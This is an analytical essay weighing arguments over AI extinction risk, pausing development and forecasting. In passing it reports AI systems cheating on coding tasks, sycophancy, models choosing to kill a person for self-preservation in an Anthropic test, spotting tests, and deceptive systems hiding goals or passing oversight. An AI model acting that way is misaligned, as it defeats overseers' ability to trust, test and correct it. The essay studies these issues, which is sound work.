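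Irving's example of how training can go wrong comes from Sparrow, a language model he worked on at DeepMind. The researchers trained it to answer factual questions without saying racist things, and it mostly did. When they then trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. This is good evidence that safe behaviour in one kind of task may not carry over to another, but weaker evidence that such failures will stay hidden until it is too late, since the researchers found this one.

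Some disputes also get settled in time to matter. El Louadi's objection about self-improvement, for example, looked much weaker a year later. Irving's claim is most convincing for questions about machines that are better than people at nearly everything, because no such machines exist to study yet.

His 50% is harder to defend as a summary of open questions. Someone completely undecided about two independent questions should put the risk that everyone dies at 75% if one bad answer is enough for that to happen, and at 25% if it takes two. But the case for acting early may hold even if the risk is far below 50%.

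### When early action is worth its cost

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 1,000, in any units, and has a 1% chance of happening. Preparing early costs 1 and removes 30% of the risk. Waiting costs nothing, and action taken later removes only 5% of the risk. The gain from acting early instead of late is

$$(0.30 - 0.05) \times 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 2.5,$$

so early action is worth its cost. If the chance of catastrophe is only 0.1%, the gain is 0.25, and waiting is better. The two options break even at 0.4%. Someone who thinks Irving's estimate is a hundred times too high should therefore still prepare.

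This argument works only for cheap preparations. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much of what they recommend costs little if the intelligence explosion never comes. A pause costs much more. If it costs 50 and the other numbers stay the same, it is worthwhile only when the chance of catastrophe is above 20%. Irving should then support a pause and someone who puts the chance at 5% should oppose it, but both should pay for the cheaper measures.

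Irving thinks a pause would mean giving up less than people expect. He told Reed that businesses have barely learned to use existing models, so the economy could keep benefiting from them for years even if companies trained no new ones. He admits a pause would still mean losing some benefits, since stronger models can do more. By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, also agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

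### Why steering requires foresight

The example so far assumes that early action reduces the risk. Suppose instead that it is as likely to add 30% to the risk as to remove 30%. The expected gain is then

$$0.5 \times 3 - 0.5 \times 3 = 0,$$

and whoever paid for it has wasted the money. This is where the comparison with home insurance breaks down. An insurance policy may turn out to be unnecessary, but it doesn't make the house more likely to burn. A treaty, a law or a pause might make a catastrophe more likely.

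People who want to slow an intelligence explosion disagree about how to do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting one sooner could make it more manageable, because if developers find more of the possible software improvements now, fewer will be left for machines to find all at once. Irving wants developers to stop. Both proposals are meant to give people more time when it matters, but at least one of them could leave them with less.

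A pause in AI development might also end the chance to build superintelligence. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, which would be hard to revive after a pause. Its author thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. It is far from clear that investors would stay away for good, especially if existing models kept making money, but anyone who worries about losing other opportunities should consider this one too.

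The general difficulty, which Bostrom raised in 1998, is that without any foresight we have no reason to steer the future. The case for preparing is compatible with the weak claim of unforeseeability but not with the strong one, because the premises of the case are forecasts. For example, someone who says that AI could make a dictatorship permanent is claiming to know something useful about a world with superintelligent machines.

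How much foresight does it take? Let $q$ be the chance that early action removes 30% of the risk, and suppose that otherwise it adds 30%. With a 1% chance of catastrophe, and late action that still reliably removes 5%, acting early is better than waiting if

$$3(2q - 1) - 0.5 > 1,$$

which means that $q$ must be above 75%. That is a lot more than a hunch, though much less than a detailed forecast. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, 60% is enough. (Whether complete ignorance should count as a 50% chance in the first place is part of the philosophical problem of cluelessness.)

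### Preparations that need little foresight

Defenders of early preparation can reply that some measures would help in almost any future. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their list of challenges is incomplete, and that most of what it leaves out might be technologies nobody has imagined. They call these "unknown unknowns", and think conceptual discoveries will be even harder to predict than inventions. They therefore favour measures that improve decisions in general, and specific measures that look good across many possible futures.

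For example, they want developers to build AI tools that check arguments and make forecasts, and governments to let civil servants use the best models. They want voters, investors and AI researchers to support the more responsible politicians and companies. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as machines doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Without such a sign, each step might look too small to justify a response.

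History offers some support for preparing without a detailed forecast, but it also shows that general measures can fail. In 1925, the year in which the thought experiment starts, countries signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. Chemists did not discover nerve gas until the 1930s, but the protocol's wording was broad enough to cover it. Germany had nerve gas in the Second World War and never used it on the battlefield, although fear of retaliation may explain that better than the treaty does. The League of Nations, a more general institution that governments had set up to keep the peace, failed to prevent the war.

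General measures can also do harm. Giving officials access to AI advice should improve their decisions if the advice is honest, but a system with goals of its own would gain influence over the government. Making the state more efficient is good under a decent government but would help a tyrant do more harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves give similar examples. Merging all advanced AI development into one project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it could also give a few people too much power. Legal rights for AI systems might give them less reason to seize power, but could also rule out some methods of controlling them.

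The reply therefore only partly succeeds. People can work towards better institutions without knowing which weapons or ideas are coming, but they do need to know that the institutions will still have some power and that the people or machines running them will use it well. Nobody could know this under the strong claim, but under the weak claim people can know it well enough to favour some measures over others, and they have good reason to start with reversible ones.

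Promises to act later are one way to limit the damage from a mistake. Many AI companies have made what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments, such as promising to strengthen security if a model can help novices build biological weapons. These commitments require little of a company until the condition is met, so they could help with the evidence dilemma, but only if tests detect the ability in time. A model that behaves differently during tests could pass the threshold undetected.

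## The case that unpredictability is a reason to go ahead

The economist Tyler Cowen accepts that AI will change the world enormously and that nobody can say how. MacAskill and Moorhouse take such uncertainty as a reason for caution. Cowen (2023), in an essay on his blog Marginal Revolution that The Free Press reprinted, concluded that "we should take the plunge". He argued roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has been good at predicting the long-term effects of a radical new technology.
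2. So every specific scenario for AI is unlikely, including human extinction, and arguing at length for one creates an illusion of predictability.
3. Refusing AI would not keep the world as it is, because the stability of recent decades is ending anyway.
4. AI offers immense benefits, and if America waits, China may take the lead.
5. So America should go ahead.

Cowen does not think safety research is pointless. He supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

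### Printing, fire and farm work

Cowen's main example is the printing press. Nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw that it would help bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, or that it would one day print the works of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen thinks it also contributed to Europe's wars of religion, but that anyone who could replay history should still choose to have it. A 15th-century ruler could have found good and partly correct arguments for banning it, such as the danger of religious conflict, but the ban would have been a terrible mistake.

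He also explains why intelligent people might reason their way into expecting disaster. Destruction is easy to describe, because one serious failure may be enough to cause it. A working society has thousands of parts that depend on each other, and nobody can say in advance how they will fit together. So an unfamiliar future looks worse the longer someone thinks about it, whether or not it will be bad.

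Here Cowen appeals to Friedrich Hayek, an economist who argued that markets coordinate people by using knowledge no single planner has. He also appeals, with a question mark, to Popper, whose argument about future knowledge supports step 1. The history of farming illustrates Hayek's point. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Someone who knew in 1900 that this would happen could easily have predicted mass unemployment, but could not have described the jobs in software and air travel that people do instead. Being unable to describe those jobs would not have been evidence that new jobs would fail to appear.

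This is a good reason to distrust pessimism that comes only from being unable to see how things will work out, but a much weaker reply to arguments based on a specific cause of disaster, such as machines with the wrong goals resisting attempts to switch them off. Destruction is easier to cause as well as easier to imagine.

### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote AI 2027, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander asks readers to suppose that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would have any idea what was about to happen, and hardly anyone would find that reassuring.

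This is unfair to Cowen in one respect, because Alexander leaves out steps 3 and 4, which contain Cowen's reasons for going ahead, when he quotes the essay. He skips from the claim that all futures are distant possibilities to the advice to take the plunge. His reply is still a serious challenge to step 2, because Cowen uses uncertainty there to play down one particular danger. Alexander says he has trouble finding a strong version of that step, and tries three.

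### Choosing a comparison class

On one reading, Cowen is relying on a base rate, which is how often something happens in similar cases. Hardly anything threatens to kill all of humanity, so people need strong evidence before they believe that something does. Since the future of AI is so uncertain, they don't have that evidence for AI.

Alexander replies that the base rate depends on what counts as a similar case. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming began, and none killed everyone, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But there have also been about a dozen occasions when one human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and he says the new species wiped out the old one each time, which suggests a risk of about 100%. There are no similar cases for the alien starship.

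Neither figure is as solid as it looks. If each of the hundred inventions had carried a 1% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all would still have been

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37,$$

or 37%. So even a perfect record cannot rule out a 1% risk, which in the last section's example was enough to justify cheap preparations. Anyone looking back would also find a perfect record however dangerous the inventions had been, because if one of them had killed everyone, nobody would be left to look. Alexander's other count is doubtful too. Some early human species lived alongside their successors for a very long time, and nobody knows how much the successors had to do with their disappearance.

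A good comparison class groups cases by something that affects the result. A fire insurer groups houses by building material, not door colour, because the material affects how easily a house burns. Doing the same for AI requires knowing why past inventions were survivable. Two likely reasons are that the inventions had no goals of their own and that people could correct their mistakes. If both will be true of superintelligence, it belongs with the printing press. If it will compete with people for resources, the extinct species are a better comparison. Choosing a base rate therefore requires answering much of the question it was meant to settle.

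Cowen still compares AI to reassuring precedents. In *AI With a Western Soul*, an interview with Sullivan and Finer (2026), he compared people who resign from AI companies over safety to workers leaving an electricity company in Edison's time because electricity could kill people. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, similarly calls history "a helpful guide" to AI. But electricity has no goals, so Cowen's comparison is reassuring only if AI systems will not have dangerous goals.

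### Dividing up the possibilities

Alexander next considers Cowen's remark that extinction is a distant possibility "just like every other future". It might mean that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible futures, so its chance is 1%. But with this reasoning, anyone can make the estimated danger as small as they like by thinking of enough harmless possibilities. The starship's crew, for example, might be scientists, missionaries, traders in need of uranium or long dead.

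The trouble is that spreading probability evenly gives different answers depending on how someone divides the outcomes. If $k$ of the $n$ outcomes on a list are catastrophes, the chance of catastrophe is $k/n$, and whoever writes the list chooses both numbers:

| List of outcomes | $k/n$ | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, or no catastrophe | 1/2 | 50% |
| Catastrophe, or one of 99 kinds of survival | 1/100 | 1% |
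| One of 99 kinds of catastrophe, or survival | 99/100 | 99% |

The rows describe the same world. Someone would need to know something about AI to have a reason to prefer one of these lists.

Cowen never said that every future was equally likely, so this may not be what he meant. He did say that every specific scenario is unlikely. That is a good objection to a detailed story such as AI 2027, but a weak one to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that many different paths lead to extinction.

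Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is open to the same objection. He asks, "are bloxors greeblic?" and says that anyone with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Suppose that every bloxor is exactly one of greeblic, mumbic or trazzic. The rule gives each a probability of 50%, which adds up to 150%, when the total must be 100%. Giving each a third fixes the total, but then the answer depends on how many kinds of bloxor we count, and dividing them into "greeblic" and "not greeblic" would again suggest a half.

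This does little to weaken Alexander's main point. His own estimate for AI was 33%, which he says he reached by thinking about the question, not by applying the rule. He is right that someone who calls a risk tiny is claiming to know something and should say what, but the same is true of someone who calls it 50%. Someone who knows nothing about the risk may do better to give no number.

### Missing proof

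Alexander's last reading of the argument is that if nobody can prove a danger, people should treat its chance as zero. He compares this to the start of the COVID pandemic. By his account, doctors said there was no evidence that the new virus could spread between people, but nobody had done the studies yet, so there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

A lack of evidence is informative only when a search would probably have found some. If a hundred good studies looked for signs that a virus spreads between people and found none, that would be reassuring. Nobody can run such studies on a superintelligence, because none exists. So the lack of proof that one would kill everyone is very weak evidence that it wouldn't.

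But Alexander's reply is about what to believe, and Cowen might only need a rule for deciding what to do. A jury can think a defendant is probably guilty and still rightly acquit, because the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Cowen might likewise admit there is a real chance of extinction and still insist that those who want to restrict AI prove their case first.

### What delay would cost

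Cowen anticipated the objection that going ahead with AI is like boarding a plane without any idea whether it can land safely. He answered that staying on the ground is not an option, because the world is changing with or without AI. AI might also help people deal with other threats to their survival.

Cowen is right that refusing AI would also have unknown consequences. But the unknowns need not be equally large on both sides. People have long experience with war and disease, and none with superintelligence. There are also many choices between refusing AI and building it as fast as possible, and Cowen supports some of them. In the 2026 interview he said he had favoured American controls on technology exports to China and would keep them.

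How much would a year's delay cost? According to a summary of a keynote by Cowen in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he expects AI to raise economic growth from about 2% a year to about 2.5%, because people and institutions adapt slowly. If it came a year later, output in every later year would be lower by

$$1 - \frac{1.02}{1.025} \approx 0.5\%.$$

Extinction would end all later output, so counting output alone, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. The economist Charles Jones, who has since joined Anthropic, thinks the gain from AI could be much larger. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his paper, suggests that growth might exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly everything. At 5%, a year's delay would reduce later output by about 3%, so it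 would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than about three percentage points to be worthwhile.

Economic output is a poor measure of the cures that people would miss. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Even if AI would have prevented all those deaths, which is far more than anyone expects of it at first, a one-year delay that lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points would, on average, save more of the people now alive than it let die.

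These sums support Cowen's case if delay would do little to reduce the risk, as he argues. According to the summary of his March 2026 column in The Free Press' *Tyler Cowen*, slowing AI down is tempting, but America's enemies won't slow down too. In 2023 he also warned that waiting might produce "a 'more Chinese' version of the alignment problem".

Some of what Cowen told Sullivan and Finer makes this less worrying. He thought that even a big American lead over China would last only two or three years, and that America would not do much with it. He also thought that AI systems everywhere resemble Western intellectuals, because most of the good training text is Western, and that making them very different would make them much stupider. If so, losing a few months of the lead would do America little harm. But he said he was "extremely uncomfortable" with the prospect of a delay long enough to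 put China ahead. His argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause by America alone than against a short one or one that China joins.

### Who should have to prove what

In a 2023 podcast, Cowen put the burden of proof on people who worry about AI risk. He argued that they need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain (*My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*).

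If people knew nothing, neither side could prove its case, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose. Those who want companies to prove that their systems are safe could use the same ignorance to stop AI. The choice of who bears the burden therefore needs a justification other than ignorance, and the obvious one is how bad it would be to be wrong in each direction.

Suppose that restricting a harmless technology costs $a$, and failing to restrict a catastrophic one costs $b$. If restrictions work, they are worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe is above

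$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Someone who thinks convicting one innocent person is as bad as freeing ten guilty ones has $a = 10$ and $b = 1$, and should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 91%. For AI, failing to act is the worse error. If a catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary law, the threshold for passing the law is about a 0.1% chance of catastrophe.

Cowen's best reply is that $a$ is larger than the worriers admit. Governments often keep powers that they took in an emergency, so a mistaken restriction may also be hard to reverse. If $a$ is 100 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 9%. This is a good argument against giving a state sweeping control over computing. It is much weaker against requiring companies to report dangerous test results, because that requirement is a small burden and a legislature can repeal it.

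Others want a much heavier burden of proof before governments regulate. Basharzad (2026) argues in *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* that governments should wait for clear evidence of widespread economic harm, and asks what market failure demands regulation now. Waiting is reasonable for job losses, which governments can compensate for afterwards, but not for extinction. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, answers the question about market failure in a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026). He argues that markets underinvest in preventing extinction because safety benefits the whole world and future generations, who don't pay for it, while competition rewards capability more than safety. If he is right, companies' willingness to go ahead is poor evidence that going ahead is best for everyone.

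Cowen has also challenged the worriers to make predictions that people could invest in. Yglesias (2026) replies in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that they already have, since they expect AI to become extremely powerful and have recommended shares in the chip maker Nvidia. Optimists recommend the same shares. The two groups disagree about the chance of extinction, but an investor can't collect on a bet that everyone will die, so market prices are unlikely to provide the proof Cowen wants.

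By 2026 Cowen sounded less agnostic. He told Sullivan and Finer that the theories that AI will kill everyone or put everyone out of work were not close to being true. He expected little change within five years, a great deal within ten to fifteen, and a "pretty fantastic" world eventually. These are forecasts, so he cannot defend them by saying that nobody can forecast. He was still unsure how well people would manage the transition, which he compared to writing a new constitution.

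That July he signed "We Must Act Now", as Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported. The open letter warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and urges institutions to prepare. It concerns jobs and living standards, not extinction. Anton Korinek, an economist who helped organise it, told Fortune's Lichtenberg (2026) that "we are driving in the fog". Cowen had argued for going ahead from much the same premise in 2023, but he could sign the letter without contradicting himself because going ahead does not rule out caution.

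## The charge that AI risk arguments are too vague to test or act on

Cowen's request for predictions that people could invest in is a mild version of a common charge, that arguments about AI risk are too vague to test or act on. Some critics complain that no observation could show the arguments to be wrong, and others that the arguments describe no believable path from capable machines to disaster. Some say that the published probabilities of extinction have no sound method behind them, or that no definite policy follows from the arguments. These complaints need separate answers, because an argument could make clear predictions and still leave a government with no idea what to do.

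### Predictions that could fail

Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's case for extinction fails this test. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and they open their essay by saying that critics tell them their work will destroy the world.

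Barnett and colleagues concede that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence. But they think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory about what training does to an AI's motives should have consequences for existing AI systems. Millions of people use these systems every day in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness tells us little, because its developers kept training it until it seemed friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be just as suspicious of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The colleague could have many motives, including a wish to poison everybody, but no one would believe that without specific evidence.

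We trust the colleague partly because we know a lot about people, and very few of them are poisoners. A closer comparison would be a job applicant who knows that the firm hires only people who bring cookies. We would learn very little from the cookies about the applicant's character, good or bad.

The essay also claims both that the theory is unfalsifiable and that friendly chatbots are evidence against it. These claims are hard to combine, because if chatbots can count against the theory, it is falsifiable and may simply be false. Barnett and colleagues respond that Yudkowsky and Soares declare their views compatible with whatever happens. That would be a fault in how two people defend the theory, and somebody else could hold the same theory and accept chatbots' behavior as a test of it.

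Yudkowsky and Soares have in fact committed themselves to more than they may have intended. In an online appendix they list six kinds of misbehaviour by real AI systems, including blackmail and cheating, and write that these "look just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts". But if misbehaviour ($M$) supports a theory ($T$), good behaviour must count against it, because

$$P(T) = P(M)\,P(T\mid M) + P(\text{not }M)\,P(T\mid \text{not }M).$$

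The theory's probability before checking for misbehaviour is a weighted average of its probabilities after finding some and after finding none, so the two results cannot both raise it. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance, and thinks misbehaviour is 90% likely if the theory is true and 60% likely if it is false. Seeing misbehaviour raises the theory's probability to 60%, and seeing none would have lowered it to 20%. So anyone who cites the list should also admit that well-behaved AI systems would have made them less confident.

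How much the list helps depends on that 60%, the chance of seeing the same misbehaviour if the theory is false. Barnett and colleagues think it is very high. They point out that people do everything on the list, so a system that learned from human writing might do it too without having any alien drives. When the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", for example, it was imitating a real person. Grok apparently did this because it was instructed not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. S.K., a forum user who responded to the essay, replies that hardly any person would turn into MechaHitler because of such an instruction. S.K. also mentions GPT-4o, which developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post about it on Reddit.

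A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay calls the dispute about alien drives a red herring, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. The commenter is right that the general case for worry doesn't require alien drives, but Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty depends on the machine's preferences being so strange that nobody survives.

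### What the arguments imply about present systems

Arguments about AI risk do have consequences for systems that people can study now, and there is evidence on both sides:

| If the argument is right | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems exploit gaps between what developers reward and what they want | Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and an update made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic | Sycophancy varies widely with training, so developers have some control over it |
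| Training leaves drives that nobody intended | GPT-4o's interest in spirals | Such behaviour is rare, and much of it resembles what people do |
| AI systems act to keep themselves running | Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a test by Anthropic | Anthropic constructed the situation |
| AI systems can behave well only while someone is testing them | Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models more often tell tests from real use | A model that recognises a test need not exploit it |
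| AI systems pursue stable goals over long tasks | Chess programs do | *The Hot Mess of AI* found in 2026 that models became less coherent as they reasoned for longer |

The evidence on rewards is probably the most solid, but it is weak evidence of anyone's foresight. As another commenter on the forum notes, researchers described the problem in 1998, before MIRI existed. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near its starting point. Anyone who knew the field would have expected similar behaviour from later systems, even without a theory of AI catastrophe.

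Sceptics often dismiss tests like Anthropic's as artificial. One of the essay's critics on the forum finds this frustrating, because the researchers only wanted to show that the behaviour was possible. A constructed test is enough to refute the claim that no current model would ever put its own survival above a person's life, though it doesn't measure how often a model would do so in an ordinary office.

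The most important prediction is the hardest to test. S.K. points out that no existing AI could survive without people or take over the world, so one with terrible goals would gain nothing by attacking now. If so, we should expect good behaviour both from safe systems and from dangerous ones that are waiting, and we can't tell them apart by watching them. Researchers would have to test the claim another way, such as by planting a hidden goal in a model and seeing whether another team can find it. If teams could reliably find such goals in increasingly capable models, believers in the theory ought to worry less.

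Some of the disagreement is about the comparison between training and evolution that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution acts only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They therefore think training is more like raising a child, and say that a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too.

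A commenter replies that developers have access to every connection but control them through a simple scoring rule, short enough to fit in DNA, which they choose largely by trial and error. Access to every connection is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what changes to make. The example of lending is also less reassuring than it seems, because when medieval Europe condemned lending at interest, its bankers became expert at disguising interest as a fee for changing currency. They had learned both the rule and how to evade it, which is close to what people fear from AI.

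### A path from capable machines to disaster

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best version of the complaint that nobody has described a believable path to catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they ask how a machine that pursues paperclips until it has used up everything people need to live would ever get that much power. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, nobody would trust it with another errand. They argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work well, so a system without common sense would fail long before it could do much harm.

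This answers the worry about a machine that misunderstands its instructions, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry about one that understands them perfectly and has other goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some deception has already appeared in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can address by looking inside a system, using other AI systems to check it, and putting several defences between it and anything important.

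Gradual promotion can screen out careless systems and still promote deceptive ones. Suppose that of 100 candidate systems, 80 are sound, 15 are careless and 5 are deceptive. A test that catches every careless system and no deceptive one leaves 85 systems and cuts the share of bad ones from 20% to about 6%. But the 5 bad systems that remain are all deceptive, and they get promoted because they pass the test.

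Barnett and colleagues make a related objection to the claim that developers get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into the time before AI can kill everyone and the time after, and say that any alignment method must work on the first try after that point. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp break. They point out that nobody could easily switch Microsoft off, yet Microsoft cannot take over the world. They add that AI systems will probably go through a period when they can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and that people can learn from what goes wrong during it.

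Developers can learn from failures they can see. S.K. responds with AI 2027, in which a system called Agent-3 acquires the wrong goals and nobody notices, because it no longer reasons in language that people can read. AI 2027 says misalignment would be much easier to notice if AI systems still reasoned mostly in honest, readable English when they began to automate research. This makes a vague disagreement about gradual progress testable, because people can check whether developers can still read their best systems' reasoning.

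Other writers reply that AI could lead to disaster in more than one way. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) describes both a sudden catastrophe caused by a rogue AI and a gradual loss of human influence. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues from history that when a smarter and better organised agent arrives, it usually rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself, and the weaker party cannot undo the result. If that pattern holds, the case for AI risk does not depend on knowing exactly how the disaster would happen.

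But the pattern applies only if the machine is an agent with purposes of its own, and Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can and should control. So the missing part of the path is mostly whether companies will build machines that act independently for long periods and put them in charge of things that matter. People can observe these business decisions as they happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor also define a "speculative" risk as one that may turn out to be zero, where research could show this. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. By contrast, no measurement could settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same group as YR4.

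The classification is reasonable, but it is no reason to worry less while the answer is unknown. Betting on a coin that has already landed under a cup is as good as betting at the same odds on one still in the air. The difference is that someone might be able to look under the cup. Astronomers could learn years before 2032 whether YR4 would hit Earth, but Irving doubts that AI researchers will get their answer in time.

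### Assumptions that nobody states

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions in academic work on AI risk. On 27 September 2024 they searched two databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for work that linked AI to terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". They found 233 items, 45 of them duplicates. They chose 110 of the other 188 to read, based on the abstracts, and at least two of the three reviewers assessed each one with a shared set of questions. They dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria and analysed the remaining 81.

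Many of the papers treat AI as a competitor to humans and measure it by its results in games and tests. Many also assume that machines will become conscious or sentient, usually without explaining how. The papers very often calculate probabilities and dates. The reviewers were most surprised that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI depends on.

The assumption about consciousness is unnecessary. Stockfish beats people at chess without wanting anything in the sense that a person does, and instrumental convergence requires only that a machine choose effective means to some end, so a paper weakens its case by making the danger depend on sentience. The omission of chips and politics is more serious, because anyone who says that a machine could seize control within days should explain which computers it would run on and who could turn them off.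 AI 2027, which appeared after the search, at least tries to explain this.

Bareis and colleagues report most of their findings with words like "many" and "almost no" instead of counts, so readers can't tell whether "many" means 25 papers or 60. They left out books and blogs, where much of the argument takes place, and they acknowledge that the databases do not cover every view in the field. They also conclude that these futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible ones that policymakers should prioritise. This goes beyond their evidence, because they say that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, and an assumption can be true even if an author doesn't state it.

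### Probabilities without a method

The reviewers suspect that numbers make guesses look objective. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had argued this in detail two years earlier in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

One way to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction is to use a base rate, but critics think nothing in the past is similar enough. Another is to calculate it from a model. Scientists can do this for asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to large ones, but nobody has such a model of AI research and politics. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median forecasting specialist gave 0.38%.

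Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record is not enough reason to trust a forecaster's estimates of rare dangers, because the record cannot show whether the forecaster exaggerates them. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first to be reliably ahead on a standard scoring rule.

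That number is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about fairly common events. If they answered the same questions, all of them about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. A simpler check is available too. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and the forecasts are right, the chance that none of the events happens is

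$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

So 300 false alarms in a row would be strong evidence of exaggeration. The main obstacle is that skill at predicting rare events such as bank failures might not carry over to predicting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe that prediction.

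They also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They argue, less convincingly, that unsure forecasters will choose the top of their range because one popular scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a zero chance to something that then happens. As they admit in a footnote, the best strategy under that rule is actually to report the average of the range. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report about 0.5%. That looks high only to people who expect the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, and it is the right figure for cost-benefit analysis.

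*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends numerical forecasts because they let others see who is consistently right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree about progress, since they recommend forecasting milestones such as AI's effects on jobs. But being right about milestones doesn't give a forecaster a track record on extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal similarly argues that data on deaths AI has already caused would probably suggest a very low risk, but that this would be the risk from today's technology and not from the machines that people fear.

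Low estimates of AI risk rest on no better method than high ones. One critic of Yudkowsky and Soares on the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance that a single being will dominate all others within ten years at under 0.001%, but called this bound "just a guess". Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader asked whether uncertainty didn't count against that claim too, and it does, because the claim compares two probabilities that, on their own account, nobody can estimate.

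Like Cowen, they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle about legitimate government can also support restrictions, because a government that lets companies build superintelligence exposes people to a danger that many of them reasonably refuse to accept.

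Even poor estimates can sometimes be enough to make a decision. Suppose a law that imposes little burden is worth passing whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeds 0.1%, and a more burdensome one only when it exceeds 9%. The two medians from the tournament would then support the first law but not the second. But individual estimates varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, which would justify both laws, and a quarter of the forecasting specialists gave figures close to zero, which might justify neither.

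Better forecasters would still have to specify how much safety work their estimates assume. Another reader of the essay observed that the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth if nobody acts is a clear idea, but the chance that AI will kill everyone if nobody acts is not, because companies already try to make their products controllable. A published figure of 10% could assume enormous efforts at safety or hardly any. A government needs to know how much a particular law would change the figure, and few people who publish a figure give that information.

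### What a government should do

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI risk arguments recommend action, but think that action would do harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. Restricting powerful models to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but would also concentrate power in those companies. Releasing models openly would spread that power, but might also release a superintelligence. They doubt that a compromise would work, or that people who expect superintelligence will ever agree with those who see AI as an ordinary technology. Some measures, such as making developers more transparent, help whichever side is right.

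The most worried people do have a definite policy. The essay from Imagining the Digital Future calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems, and says that other efforts to make society resilient mean nothing if humanity goes extinct. Governments may not agree to such a ban or enforce it, but the proposal is not vague. The charge of vagueness fits people who say only that AI might be dangerous.

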